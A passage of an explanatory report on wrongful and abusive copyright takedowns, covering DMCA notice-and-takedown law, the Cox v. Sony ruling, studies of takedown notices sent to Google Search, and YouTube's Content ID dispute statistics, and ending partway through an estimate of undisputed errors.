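# Errors and abuse in automated copyright takedown, and what they predict for AI enforcement

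## How takedown systems work and how their errors are measured

Copyright takedown is the removal of material from an online service because a copyright owner, or software acting on the owner's behalf, has identified it as infringing. In the United States, the procedure comes from section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998. In what lawyers call notice and takedown, a copyright owner sends a notice and the service removes the material, which preserves the service's protection from liability for what its users upload. Since 2007, YouTube has also run Content ID, which compares uploads with files from approved rightsholders and acts on a match without waiting for a notice. YouTube counted more than a billion Content ID claims in the second half of 2023.

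Both systems sometimes act against lawful material. An uploader may own the work, hold a licence, use something in the public domain, or rely on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and parody. The same risk exists in newer systems, including AI models that moderate social media posts, takedown channels for intimate images, and the software AI companies use to block requests or suspend accounts. Copyright enforcement is much older than these systems, so researchers have had more time to study its errors.

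### Notice and takedown, step by step

Section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* protects four kinds of service from money damages for their users' infringement: internet access providers, caches that keep temporary copies, hosts that store users' material, and search tools that link to it. These protections are called "safe harbours". Three of the four depend on notice and takedown, as the U.S. Copyright Office explains in *Section 512 of Title 17*. Access providers are the exception because they store nothing they could take down. The steps below apply to hosts, such as YouTube.

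The host registers an agent with the Copyright Office to receive notices, and an owner who finds an infringing copy writes to that agent. The notice must include a signature, identify the copyrighted work, identify the material to remove and where to find it, and give contact details. The sender must also declare a good-faith belief that neither the owner, the owner's agent nor the law authorises the use. The sender must state that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender is authorised to act for the owner. The perjury clause covers only this claim of authority, not the accusation of infringement. The sender does not have to include proof of ownership.

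A host that receives a valid notice must "expeditiously" remove the material or disable access to it. The statute sets no deadline in hours or days and doesn't require the host to decide whether the accusation is right. If a notice lacks some of the required parts but identifies the work, the material and the sender, the host must contact the sender or otherwise help complete the notice before it can treat it as void.

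The uploader becomes involved only after the removal. The host must take reasonable steps to notify the uploader promptly, and the uploader can then send a counter-notice, a formal statement that the removal was a mistake, which starts the procedure for restoring the material. Every service that wants a safe harbour also needs a policy for terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", a phrase that Congress left undefined. Services commonly keep count by recording a penalty, called a strike, against an account after each removal. Section 512 does not require anyone to monitor uploads for infringement.

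### What each kind of mistake costs the service

A host that removes material in good faith is not liable to the uploader, even if a court later finds that the material did not infringe. To keep this immunity after acting on a notice, the host only has to notify the uploader and process any counter-notice. The sender bears the penalty for a knowingly false notice.

A platform that leaves infringing material up risks statutory damages, which a copyright owner can collect without proving any loss. *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) puts these damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

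A rough calculation shows how lopsided a host's incentives are. Suppose that a video will earn the host $1 if it stays up, and that the host would owe the minimum of $750 if it ignored a valid notice. Keeping the video then pays only if the chance that it infringes is below 1 in 750. Owners do not sue over every ignored notice. If they sued and won over one valid notice in a hundred, the threshold would rise to about 13%, but with the maximum award for wilful infringement it would fall to 1 in 1,500. These figures leave out the cost of having someone review the video, which for most notices would exceed a dollar by itself. Some hosts still refuse dubious notices to keep their users' goodwill, although the law gives them little financial reason to do so.

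### Whether Cox v. Sony changed the incentive

On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a case about when a service provider is liable for its users' infringement. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, an agent for the record companies sent it 163,148 notices of infringement on subscribers' connections, and Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. It is no longer enough to show that the provider knew about infringement and did too little to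 stop it.

The record companies objected that this would leave the safe harbour without a purpose. Justice Thomas answered for the majority that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses" and imposes no liability of its own. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, wrote that the ruling made the safe harbour obsolete.

For access providers that may be close to the truth, but they never had to take anything down. Hosts differ, the law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) argues in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, because contributory liability is not their only risk. They can also face direct liability for their own copying or display, and vicarious liability for profiting from infringement that they had the right and ability to stop. Neither requires knowledge or intent, and the Court did not rule on either. The safe harbour covers both, so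 Ochoa expects hosts to keep honouring notices. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) also deny that the DMCA is a dead letter, though they point out that a host can now argue that it lacked intent even after a notice about a specific file.

Lower courts have since ruled both ways. Six days after the decision, a federal judge in California let a photographer's company proceed with its suit against Twitter over pictures that had allegedly stayed up despite its notices. The judge excluded 38 of the 111 pictures because the three-year time limit for suing had run out, but accepted all three theories of liability and treated the failure to remove the pictures as Twitter's own display of them. Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, doubts that this reasoning would survive an appeal, and notes that another California judge rejected a similar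 direct-infringement argument against YouTube in June. Goldman's *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* reports that over the summer eBay and Google won dismissal of claims that they had knowingly left infringing items up. The eBay ruling is weak evidence of how courts will treat hosts that ignore notices, because eBay had apparently honoured them and the plaintiff had no lawyer.

Google has also changed its litigation strategy. It dropped its safe-harbour defence after the Cox ruling in a suit by textbook publishers over advertisements for counterfeit books, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026). This is some evidence that the protection is worth less than it was, but not that Google has stopped processing notices. Hosts that openly court infringers still risk liability. A Seattle judge refused to use Cox to undo a judgment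 of about $42 million against a company that had advertised "DMCA Ignored" hosting, Van der Sar reports in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*. Congress may yet act. The head of the Copyright Office told senators in May that the decision had "left a bit of a hole in the law", according to Moreno's *Copyright Chief Says Cox Ruling Merits Congressional Action* (2026).

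Cox lowered the expected cost of leaving material up, though the courts have not settled by how much. It did not raise the cost of removing lawful material. When a host receives a doubtful notice about a video worth a dollar, removal is probably still the cheaper choice.

### Content ID

A takedown under Section 512 starts with a complaint from the copyright owner. Content ID does not need one, and no statute requires platforms to use it. Sag (2025), in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, uses the term "DMCA-plus" for such private agreements, which large platforms and rightsholders have made against the background of the safe harbours.

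A rightsholder approved by YouTube supplies a reference file of the audio or video to look for, and chooses in advance what should happen when an upload matches it. The system scans new uploads and then older ones, starting with the most recent and popular. A match produces a claim, which YouTube's *What is a claim?* defines as an assertion of copyright ownership on a video. The rightsholder's chosen policy then applies automatically. It can block the video, monetise it with advertisements, or only track its viewing figures. The advertising revenue goes to the rightsholder, who sometimes shares it with the uploader. The policy can differ by country, so a record company can earn money from a video in France and block it in Germany. For music, rightsholders most often choose to monetise, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*.

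A claim does not give the uploader a strike. The uploader can dispute it, but the dispute goes to the claimant, and YouTube does not mediate. If the two sides still disagree, the claimant can send a formal removal request, which starts the statutory procedure and can lead to a strike.

The software detects that two recordings are alike but doesn't determine whether the uploader had a right to use the recording, so even a perfect match can produce a wrong claim. YouTube gives the example of a talk show whose owner supplies a whole episode as a reference file, including a clip from a guest's new film. Content ID then claims the filmmaker's own upload. The matching worked as designed, and the mistake was in the reference file. Because claims are automatic, one such file can affect thousands of videos.

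### Four ways to count errors

The error rate of a takedown system depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose a filter checks 1,000,000 uploads, of which 1% infringe. It catches 99% of the infringing uploads and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Its 9,900 wrong flags amount to 1% of the non-infringing uploads, but half of all the uploads it flags.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
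| Infringing uploads | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Lawful uploads | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| All uploads | 19,800 | 980,200 | 1,000,000 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of lawful items that the system wrongly acts against, which here is 9,900 out of 990,000, or 1%. The *wrong-action share*, which statisticians call the false discovery rate, is the share of the system's actions that are wrong, which here is 9,900 out of 19,800, or half. A company could truthfully advertise the 1% rate even though a video removed by the same filter would have a 50% chance of being lawful.

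The gap arises because lawful uploads outnumber infringing ones 99 to 1, so that a small error rate on the large group yields as many flags as a high success rate on the small one. If *p* is the share of uploads that infringe, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the false positive rate, then

wrong-action share = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*].

The share of the same filter's actions that are wrong falls to about 8% if 10% of uploads infringe, and rises to 91% if only 0.1% do. When 1% of uploads infringe, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,000 lawful uploads to bring that share down to 1%.

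Services seldom know which uploads are lawful, and complaints are what they can count most easily. The *dispute rate* is the share of actions that the affected users challenge, and the *overturn rate* is the share of challenged actions that the service or the claimant reverses. Neither rate measures the wrong-action share. Suppose that half of the 19,800 flagged uploaders were flagged wrongly, that 297 object, 198 with lawful videos and 99 with infringing ones, and that a reviewer decides every case correctly. The dispute rate is 1.5% and the overturn rate is two-thirds. A far better filter that also makes 19,800 flags, only 198 (1%) of them wrong, would have the same dispute and overturn rates if all 198 wrongly flagged uploaders objected, along with 99 of the others.

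Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all actions that were reversed, here 1%. If those reversals were all correct, at least 1% of actions were wrong. But some Content ID reversals may be mistaken, because a dispute succeeds if the claimant releases the claim or doesn't respond within 30 days, and a claimant who doesn't respond may still have had a valid claim.

Different kinds of study therefore answer different questions:

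| Kind of study | False positive rate | Wrong-action share | Dispute rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers review a sample of notices | No | Rough estimate | No | No |
| A service publishes counts of its actions and disputes | No | At best a floor | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers upload material that they know to be lawful | Yes, for that material | No | No | Only for their own test disputes |
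| Lawsuits and individual complaints | No | No | No | No |
| Auditors check a random sample of all uploads, flagged or not | Yes | Yes | Only with dispute records | Only with dispute records |

Reviewers of notices cannot calculate a false positive rate because they have no count of the lawful pages that the sender's software did not flag. Their estimate of the wrong-action share is also rough because they judge each notice on its face. They can spot a notice that names the wrong film, but usually not a licence that the uploader holds, so they count questionable notices rather than proven errors. With test uploads, researchers know the right answer for every item, but 50 hand-picked clips of birdsong or classical piano do not represent what people upload. A random audit would resolve most of these problems, but it needs access that only the service can give.

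None of the four measures separates mistakes from abuse, since a wrong removal counts the same whatever its cause. YouTube does separate them in its reports on removal requests. It classes a request as invalid when the sender misunderstands copyright or the form, as when a fan asks for a removal on a musician's behalf without permission. It classes a request as abusive when its reviewers judge it to be a deliberate and probably false claim of ownership, as when someone pretends to have made a video before its real author did. This depends on the reviewers' judgement of intent, and YouTube counts as abusive only the requests they caught and rejected, so a false notice that fools them is recorded as an ordinary removal.

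## Takedown notices to Google Search: how many were questionable

Most of what researchers know about the quality of takedown notices comes from Google Search, because for years no other company had a long public record of the notices it received. In 2002, after critics attacked it for dropping an anti-Scientology website from its search results at the Church of Scientology's request, Google began sending copies of its notices to a public archive, first called Chilling Effects and now Lumen.

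Unlike a host, Google acts on a takedown notice by removing a link from its search results, so the page itself stays online. The page's owner may never find out, because section 512 doesn't require a search engine to tell the people whose links it removes.

### The first count, 2002 to 2005

Urban and Quilter (2006) made the first systematic study of these notices in *Efficient Process or Chilling Effects*. They read and classified all 876 notices that the archive had received between January 2002 and August 2005. When they released an early version, Goldman (2005), in *DMCA Online Safe Harbor Empirical Study by Urban and Quilter*, knew of no earlier empirical study of section 512 notices.

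Ten years later, Urban returned to the archive with Karaganis and Schofield. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) begins with the earlier results, in which nearly 10% of the 876 notices lacked something the statute requires. Another 31% raised serious doubts about the copyright claim itself, because copyright protects the material weakly or not at all, or because the target had a plausible defence such as fair use.

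At the time, copyright owners still sent nearly all notices to Google (98.5%) themselves, without an agent. The film and music industries together accounted for only 3% of the notices about search results. According to Urban and Quilter's summary, reproduced in CopyCense (2005), 57% of the notices to Google came from businesses targeting apparent competitors.

Between 2001 and 2008 Google received 1,354 requests to remove search results. In 2012 it received 441,370 notices, which contained more than 54 million requests because a single notice can list thousands of links. A *request* is a demand to remove one item, usually one link, and is the unit that Urban and colleagues counted in 2016.

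### Automated requests to Web Search

The new sample came from all 288,675 notices that reached the archive between May and October 2013. They contained 108,331,663 requests, 99.8% of which concerned Google Web Search. Software drew requests at random, and Berkeley law students examined 1,826 of them by hand, comparing the work the sender named with the linked material. The students followed a detailed handbook, and the researchers spot-checked their decisions.

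All the requests in this sample appeared to come from automated systems. Agents hired by copyright owners now sent 92% of the requests, and more than 95% came through a Google programme for trusted bulk senders. Music companies accounted for 44% of the requests, the adult industry for 28%, and film and television companies for 17%. About 70% pointed to torrent or file-search sites, where infringement is common, and only 0.3% pointed to personal websites or blogs.

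In 4.2% of the requests, the link clearly led to something other than the work named. Many of these errors look like the result of crude keyword matching. An agent for HBO, enforcing the copyright in the series *Girls*, asked Google to remove an episode of *New Girl*. BPI, the British record industry's trade association, complained about songs by Usher but linked to a film called *The House of Usher*. Another HBO request, on behalf of the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*, targeted the 280th page of a site's results for "real estate agent". Other errors have no obvious explanation, such as a request about the series *Newsroom* that linked to a Dutch e-book.

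Scaled up to the full six months, 4.2% is about 4.5 million requests. Urban and colleagues give a range of 2 to 7 million, which is wider than necessary because they applied the margin of error for a share near 50%, 2.29 percentage points, to every result. For a share of 4.2% in a sample of this size, the usual formula gives a margin of about 0.9 points, or a range of roughly 3.5 to 5.5 million requests.

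The reviewers found a much larger group of requests, 28.4%, questionable but not plainly wrong, counting a request once even if it had several problems. The most common problem was poor identification. In 10.6% of requests, the reviewers had trouble finding the allegedly infringing item, typically because the link led to a page of search results listing many works. In at least 4.6%, the sender had not identified any specific copyrighted work, even though the reviewers accepted any title or description, however vague.

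Google's online form had almost eliminated missing signatures and contact details, but identification problems were more common than in the notices Urban and Quilter studied. The form can reject a notice with an empty field but can't check whether a link leads to the right work.

Another 7.3% of requests had features that favoured a fair use defence. Most of these targeted remixes, mashups or cover versions, or pages that listed them. The reviewers did not do a full legal analysis, so this figure counts requests that deserved a closer look. A further 2.3% concerned something other than copyright, such as a trademark.

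### Requests from individuals and small businesses

Almost all the requests in the archive are for Web Search, so a random sample would include few of any other kind. Urban and colleagues therefore drew a separate sample from the requests to Google Image Search. Reviewers examined 1,732 of the roughly 33,400 Image Search requests from the same six months. Copyright claimants sent 94% of them directly, and few if any seem to have been automated.

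Of these requests, 70.2% raised serious questions about their validity. One person in Sweden, given the pseudonym Ella Miller, sent 52.9% of the requests in the sample. She was in a dispute over modelling photographs and wanted Google to remove forum threads and blog posts that she described as defamatory or threatening. None of her requests was a real copyright complaint. Without them, the questionable share falls to 36.8%.

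| Problem | Web Search | Image Search, without Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Any question about validity | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| Link leads to a different work | 4.2% | Not given |
| Work or target poorly identified | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Not a copyright matter, or only weakly protected | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Sender may not own the copyright | Not given | 6.1% |
| Work probably in the public domain | Not given | 1.0% |

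The 70.2% figure for Image Search better reflects what Google's staff had to deal with in those months, since they received Miller's requests along with everyone else's. The lower figure is a better guide to what an ordinary sender does and to what another service might receive. Even the lower figure depends on few people, because seven senders, including Miller, accounted for 78% of the sample.

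Most of the automated systems' errors were misidentifications. The companies behind the systems knew copyright law and owned valuable works, but their software could not reliably detect those works on a page. People writing their own requests usually pointed to the right picture but made a doubtful legal claim about it. Some wanted a photograph of themselves removed for privacy, although the copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. Others objected to a competitor's use of a product photograph. A French theme park asked Google to remove images because they no longer matched its branding.

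The two groups also targeted different kinds of page. Excluding Miller, a quarter of the Image Search requests concerned social media and 16% concerned personal websites or blogs. More than half of those with a possible fair use defence targeted news sites. A mistaken Image Search request is therefore more likely to hide something a person wrote or published than a mistaken request about a pirate site's search results. But automation produced far more doubtful requests, around 30 million in six months compared with roughly 23,000 for Image Search.

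The table does not show that software is more accurate than people, because the samples also differ in the senders' legal knowledge, the kind of work and the kind of website. Madigan and Hartline (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, argue that the Image Search results cast doubt on the study's call for more human review. But the people who sent those requests had a grievance and often knew little about copyright, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how well a trained and disinterested reviewer would do. A reviewer would have caught the *New Girl* error just by opening the link.

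Google caught many of the questionable Image Search requests. It removed 58.8% of the links and refused to remove the other 41.2%. But 70.2% of the requests were questionable, so even if every refused request was one of these, the remaining 29% of all requests were questionable and still succeeded. That is at least four in ten of the questionable requests.

### How automated sending leads to automated removal

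Urban and colleagues also surveyed and interviewed people at 29 online services and several large senders of notices. They sort the services into three types. *DMCA Classic* services receive perhaps dozens or hundreds of notices a year, and a person reads each one. *DMCA Auto* services receive tens of thousands or millions, and use software to process most of them. *DMCA Plus* services do more than the statute requires, as YouTube does with Content ID. They may filter uploads, let trusted companies delete material directly, or block new copies of a file they have removed.

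Only nine of the 29 services used any Auto or Plus measures, but those nine included some of the largest in their fields. The sample left out small copyright owners and the users whose material was removed. It was also not statistically representative, so it is better evidence of how the types work than of how common each one is.

Large copyright owners began using software to search for infringing copies in the early to mid-2000s. They told the interviewers that they had little choice, because pirate sites were using software to copy files across several domains and change the links faster than anyone could report them by hand. One service that had received fewer than ten notices a month around 2009 was receiving more than a million requests a month by the time of the interviews, too many for its staff to read.

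Services in this position build online forms, bulk submission tools and faster channels for trusted senders. These tools make requests easier to process but also easier to send, so senders have less reason to be selective. The volume rises again, and the service has to automate more of its decisions. One service's system immediately removes whatever a trusted sender reports, then notifies the user. The evidence does not establish that online forms alone increased the number of notices, since some services saw an increase after introducing one and others did not.

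As a result, often nobody on either side looks at the material. The sender's software matches a title, and the recipient's software checks that the request is complete. Several senders told the interviewers that they had people check some of the results, and some said they gave fan sites more scrutiny than piracy sites. The 2013 sample suggests that not all of them did this well. MarkMonitor, an agent for companies including Microsoft and CBS, sent about 57,000 requests to remove links to four file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012. Such requests do little harm because there is nothing left to remove, but an occasional look at the results would have exposed the problem.

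Classic services receive fewer requests and can review them more carefully. In 2014 Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, received 21 takedown requests and rejected 76% of them, while Reddit received 176 and rejected 62%. But small volumes do not guarantee careful review. Four of the services interviewed removed everything they were asked to, and most said they leaned towards removal when in doubt. Staff at one described a refusal as "betting the company", which is consistent with the lopsided penalties described in the previous section.

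### What the critics dispute

News outlets widely reported the 28.4% figure, and supporters of stronger copyright enforcement attacked it. Madigan and Hartline call the report "a policy piece masquerading as an independent study". A longer critique on Nova Southeastern University's copyright blog, *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, emphasizes that Google helped pay for the report.

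Google funded the study through a gift to the American Assembly, the institute at Columbia University where Karaganis worked, and the Sloan Foundation also contributed. Urban and colleagues disclose both grants at the front of the report and write that neither funder directed the work or saw any results before publication. The Nova Southeastern critique accepts this, but argues that Urban and colleagues shared Google's outlook anyway, and points out that their proposals for changing the law would mostly burden senders of notices. That is a good reason to treat the proposals with some caution, but a weaker objection to the counts, because Urban and colleagues published examples with links to the original notices and offered their data to other researchers.

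The critics are right that the sample is almost entirely about Google. More than 99.99% of the requests in the archive for those months went to Google, and the archive did not include YouTube. The researchers write that the results "cannot be extrapolated to the entire world of notice sending". The critics are also right that many journalists wrongly reported that the researchers had reviewed 108 million requests. They reviewed 1,826, plus 1,732 for Image Search. But a random sample of that size is large enough to describe the 108 million, as the Nova Southeastern critique acknowledges.

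According to the same critique, Miller's share of the Image Search sample was bad luck, and the researchers should have drawn another sample. This is wrong, because if one person supplies half of a large random sample, that person almost certainly supplied about half of the requests it was drawn from, so a second sample would give much the same result.

Much of the dispute is over the word "questionable", which many readers took to mean "wrong". Madigan and Hartline object that remixes and cover versions are not automatically fair use, and that a sender does not act in bad faith merely because someone might raise that defence. They add that some of the mismatches may be ambiguous, for example because a page changed after the sender complained. The Nova Southeastern critique objects that Urban and colleagues group clerical errors with abuse. Urban and colleagues write that the requests cannot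 be called invalid "without further investigation", but others repeated the figure without that qualification.

The headline share of questionable Web Search requests depends a good deal on whether the disputed categories count as defects, though no reasonable definition brings it close to zero. Without the 7.3% of requests that raised fair use, at least 21.1% remain questionable. Excluding every request that failed to identify the work or the target properly as well leaves at least 5.7%.

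The reviewers may also have undercounted questionable requests. In 26% of cases, the targeted page had disappeared before they could look at it, and they assumed the request was valid unless something else suggested otherwise. If the missing pages contained the wrong work as often as the others did, the share of mismatches would rise from 4.2% to about 5.7%. Google had also withheld duplicate requests from the archive, along with some of the letters, faxes and emails it had rejected.

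Both critiques cite Google's compliance with about 97% of requests as a reason to doubt that nearly 30% were questionable. But the compliance rate shows only what Google did with the requests, and the lopsided penalties gave it good reason to grant doubtful ones. Even if all of the 2.5% of requests that Google refused in the sample period were questionable, about 26% of all requests were questionable and still granted. Google was far stricter with Image Search, where most senders were not members of its trusted programme.

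The 2013 sample supports only a rough estimate of the share of Google's Web Search removals that were wrong. A cautious figure, based on clear mismatches, is around 4%. The true share could be several times higher if many of the identification and fair use problems were real errors, but the reviewers could not tell from the notices whether they were.

### Five billion requests in 2025

Google Search now receives in about eight days as many requests as the archive collected in those six months. It handled more than five billion during 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, with the following results:

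| Google's response | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Removed the link | 54% |
| Link was not in the index | 35% |
| Duplicate of an earlier request | 8% |
| Took no action | 3% |

The 35% are links that Google had not yet listed, often because a pirate site had just created them or because the sender's software had guessed their addresses. Google puts these links on a block list to keep them from appearing later, so a mistake can hide a page before anyone could find it through Google.

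The 3% in the last row are mistakes that Google avoided, because "no action" is its response when it sees something wrong with a request. The mistakes that matter to a website owner are among the 54%, where Google removed the link, and the table doesn't show how many there are. If one in ten of the removed links were lawful, Google would have wrongly removed 270 million links, and the last row would still be 3%. That figure would fall if Google's software became worse at spotting bad requests, so it isn't the error rate.

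TorrentFreak reports that Google is good at catching faulty requests against well-known sites, such as Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and government pages, "as long as the targeted sites have a certain audience and reputation". Small blogs lack that protection, so the errors Google misses are likely to fall on people with few readers and little chance of drawing attention to the mistake.

Even as a measure of refusals, 3% is slightly low, because the total includes duplicates and links outside the index, which left Google with no live link to remove. Of the requests that Google either granted or refused, it refused about 5%.

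The 2013 results may also not hold for 2025, because the senders have changed. Link-Busters, an agent for many large book publishers, sent more than 3.2 billion of the five billion requests. It concentrates on "shadow libraries", sites that offer pirated books, and TorrentFreak considers its record good. If that is right, the overall share of wrong removals may be lower than it was in 2013. But that average would be a poor guide to the remaining 1.8 billion requests, whose senders vary widely in quality.

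A random sample of 2,000 removed links would be enough for a better estimate. If reviewers found that 4% were wrongly removed, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. Someone would have to save each page at the time of the request, because a quarter of the pages targeted in the 2013 sample had disappeared before reviewers checked them.

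## What YouTube's own figures show about Content ID

Researchers had to sample the takedown notices Google received because nobody had counted the bad ones. For Content ID, YouTube has reported since December 2021 how many claims rightsholders made, how many of those claims uploaders disputed, and how the disputes ended. These counts cover every claim, so they have no sampling error. But they show only what uploaders and claimants did, because YouTube doesn't decide who was right.

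### From claim to formal removal

YouTube checks a video during upload and warns the uploader of any match. The uploader can then cut out the music or footage, accept the claim, or dispute it. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* lists three valid grounds for a dispute: the uploader has the necessary rights, an exception such as fair use applies, or the system has misidentified the video.

The claimant has 30 days to respond. It can release the claim, reinstate it, or send a formal removal request, which takes the video down and gives the channel a strike. If it does nothing, the claim lapses. YouTube holds the video's advertising revenue in the meantime and pays it to whoever wins, according to *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026).

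An uploader whose dispute fails may be able to appeal. The same claimant decides the appeal, because YouTube says it cannot know who owns or has licensed a work. At this stage, the claimant can no longer just reinstate the claim, and has seven days to release it or send a formal removal request. If the claimant doesn't respond, the claim ends, as it does at the dispute stage. YouTube shortened the appeal deadline from 30 days in September 2022. It also introduced an option for eligible uploaders to skip the dispute and start with the appeal when a claim blocks their video.

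A claimant who rejects an appeal can ask YouTube to remove the video immediately or in seven days. If the claimant chooses the delay, the uploader can still avoid a strike by cancelling the appeal or deleting the video. Once the video is removed, the uploader's only remaining option within the procedure is to file a counter-notice.

YouTube published these counts for claims made between July and December 2023:

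| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 | |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 | 0.41% of claims |
| Appeals that skipped the dispute | 94,343 | 0.01% of claims |
| Successful disputes | 2,775,188 | 66.4% of disputes |
| Failed disputes | 1,405,147 | 33.6% of disputes |
| Appeals after a failed dispute | 84,665 | 6.0% of failed disputes |
| Successful appeals | 97,175 | 54.3% of all appeals |
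| Failed appeals | 81,833 | 45.7% of all appeals |
| Formal removals after an appeal | 13,486 | 16.5% of failed appeals |
| Counter-notices | 2,996 | 22.2% of those removals |

The successes include claims that lapsed, which YouTube does not count separately.

Uploaders got 0.28% of all claims reversed through disputes and appeals. After a failed dispute, 94% of uploaders gave up, but even if all 1,320,482 of them had been in the right, the figure would have been only 0.41%. The 1,011,862,627 claims that nobody challenged could include many more errors. If 1% of those claims were wrong, the errors would outnumber all the successful challenges by more than three to one.

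YouTube counts a claim as unchallenged even if the uploader cleared it by editing out the material. Someone with a good fair use defence might do that just to save time, so the lack of a challenge does not mean that the uploader agreed with the claim.

The success rate for appeals is hard to interpret because YouTube reports a single figure for two different groups. Slightly more than half of the appeals came from uploaders who had skipped the dispute step, so the claimants were reviewing the objection for the first time. In the other appeals, the claimant had already rejected a dispute. If nearly all the appeals in the first group succeeded, claimants in the second group almost never changed their minds, but the combined figure is also consistent with every claimant in the second group changing their mind.

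Most failed appeals did not end in a removal. In 68,347 cases the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video. Some of these uploaders presumably realised they had no case, while others may have had a good one but backed down to avoid a strike.

### The figures from 2021 to 2025

In 2025 YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims, of which uploaders disputed 12,840,608, or 0.51%. These figures come from YouTube's transparency report, as reported in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders won 67.42% of the disputes and about 75% of the appeals. Only 10,698 claims, about one in 234,000, reached the stage where the rightsholder had to sue to keep the video down, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

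The table compares 2025 with earlier periods. The figures for early 2021 and early 2022 come from YouTube's reports, those for late 2021 from TorrentFreak (2022), and most of those for 2024 from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

| Period | Claims | Disputes | Dispute rate | Disputes won by uploaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2021 | 722,649,569 | 3,698,019 | 0.51% | Over 60% |
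| July–December 2021 | About 760 million | 3.8 million | 0.5% | 62% |
| January–June 2022 | 757,993,607 | 3,690,786 | 0.49% | Over 55% |
| July–December 2023 | 1,016,137,305 | 4,180,335 | 0.41% | 66% |
| 2024 | 2.2 billion | About 12 million | 0.54% | 70% |
| 2025 | 2,502,941,368 | 12,840,608 | 0.51% | 67% |

Claims per month rose by nearly three-quarters between early 2021 and 2025, but the dispute rate hardly changed. It was lowest in the first half of 2023, at about 0.40%, according to TorrentFreak (2024).

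These small changes in the dispute rate don't necessarily reflect changes in accuracy. Between late 2023 and 2025, the rate rose by about a quarter, as did the share of claims that uploaders successfully disputed. The published counts are consistent with Content ID becoming less accurate, uploaders becoming more willing to object, or claimants becoming slower to answer disputes.

The counts also exclude some late disputes, because uploaders can dispute a claim at any time and YouTube recorded its figures for late 2023 in April 2024.

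### Automatic and manual claims

Some rightsholders can also search YouTube themselves and claim videos that the software missed. YouTube counted 3,723,117 of these manual claims in the second half of 2023, or 0.37% of all claims. Uploaders disputed 0.97% of them, compared with 0.42% of automatic claims. In 2024 the rates were 1.13% and 0.54%, a gap of about the same size.

In its first report, YouTube acknowledges that matching technology can't take fair use into account, but says that manual claims are still disputed more than twice as often as automated ones. YouTube is hinting that people make more mistakes than software, but the figures may not justify that conclusion.

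But people and software claim different kinds of videos. Rightsholders make manual claims on videos the software missed, which YouTube says are often copies altered to evade detection or videos that use the work only briefly. An uploader who used a few seconds of a film in a review has a better fair use argument than one who uploaded the whole film. Timing may also matter, because an uploader often learns of an automatic match before publishing and can edit the video, whereas a manual claim may arrive when the video is already attracting viewers and earning money. Manual claims could therefore attract more disputes even if people would make no more mistakes than the software on the same videos.

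Because manual claims are so rare, they account for few disputes. The rates for late 2023 imply about 36,000 disputes over manual claims, less than 1% of the total, and 4.2 million over automatic ones.

### How many claims could be wrong

Uploaders won about 8.66 million disputes in 2025, or 0.35% of all claims. The number of wrong claims could be lower or higher.

The share of wrong claims could be lower because a claimant who stays silent may have had a valid claim. YouTube does not publish the number of claims that lapsed, but a little evidence comes from an experiment by Berkowitz (2023) to measure the false positive rates of Content ID and Facebook's Rights Manager. Arnórsson and colleagues report that, of 29 disputed claims, claimants explicitly released eight and let 21 lapse. If the same split held in 2025, and if every lapsed claim was valid, only about 2.4 million of the successful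 disputes concerned wrong claims, or 0.1% of all claims. Both assumptions are doubtful, because 29 claims are too small a sample to generalize to millions, and a claimant with an invalid claim has at least as much reason to ignore a dispute as one with a valid claim.

Rightsholders may also leave disputes unanswered to save money. YouTube had paid them over $9 billion in advertising revenue from Content ID claims by the end of 2022, and over $12 billion by the end of 2024. In those two years it paid about $3 billion and rightsholders made about 4.2 billion claims, or roughly 70 cents per claim. This is only an average, and a few popular videos probably earn much of the money. For a typical video, paying someone to read the dispute would cost a rightsholder more than it could gain by winning.

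The same arithmetic applies to uploaders, which is one reason the number of wrong claims could be much higher than 8.66 million. Someone who would recover less than a dollar has little reason to dispute a wrong claim, and someone who earned nothing from the video may have none.

The number of undisputed errors depends on one unknown, the share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute. Call it *d*. If every successful dispute concerned a wrong claim, and every dispute over a wrong claim succeeded, then

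wrong claims = successful disputes / *d*.

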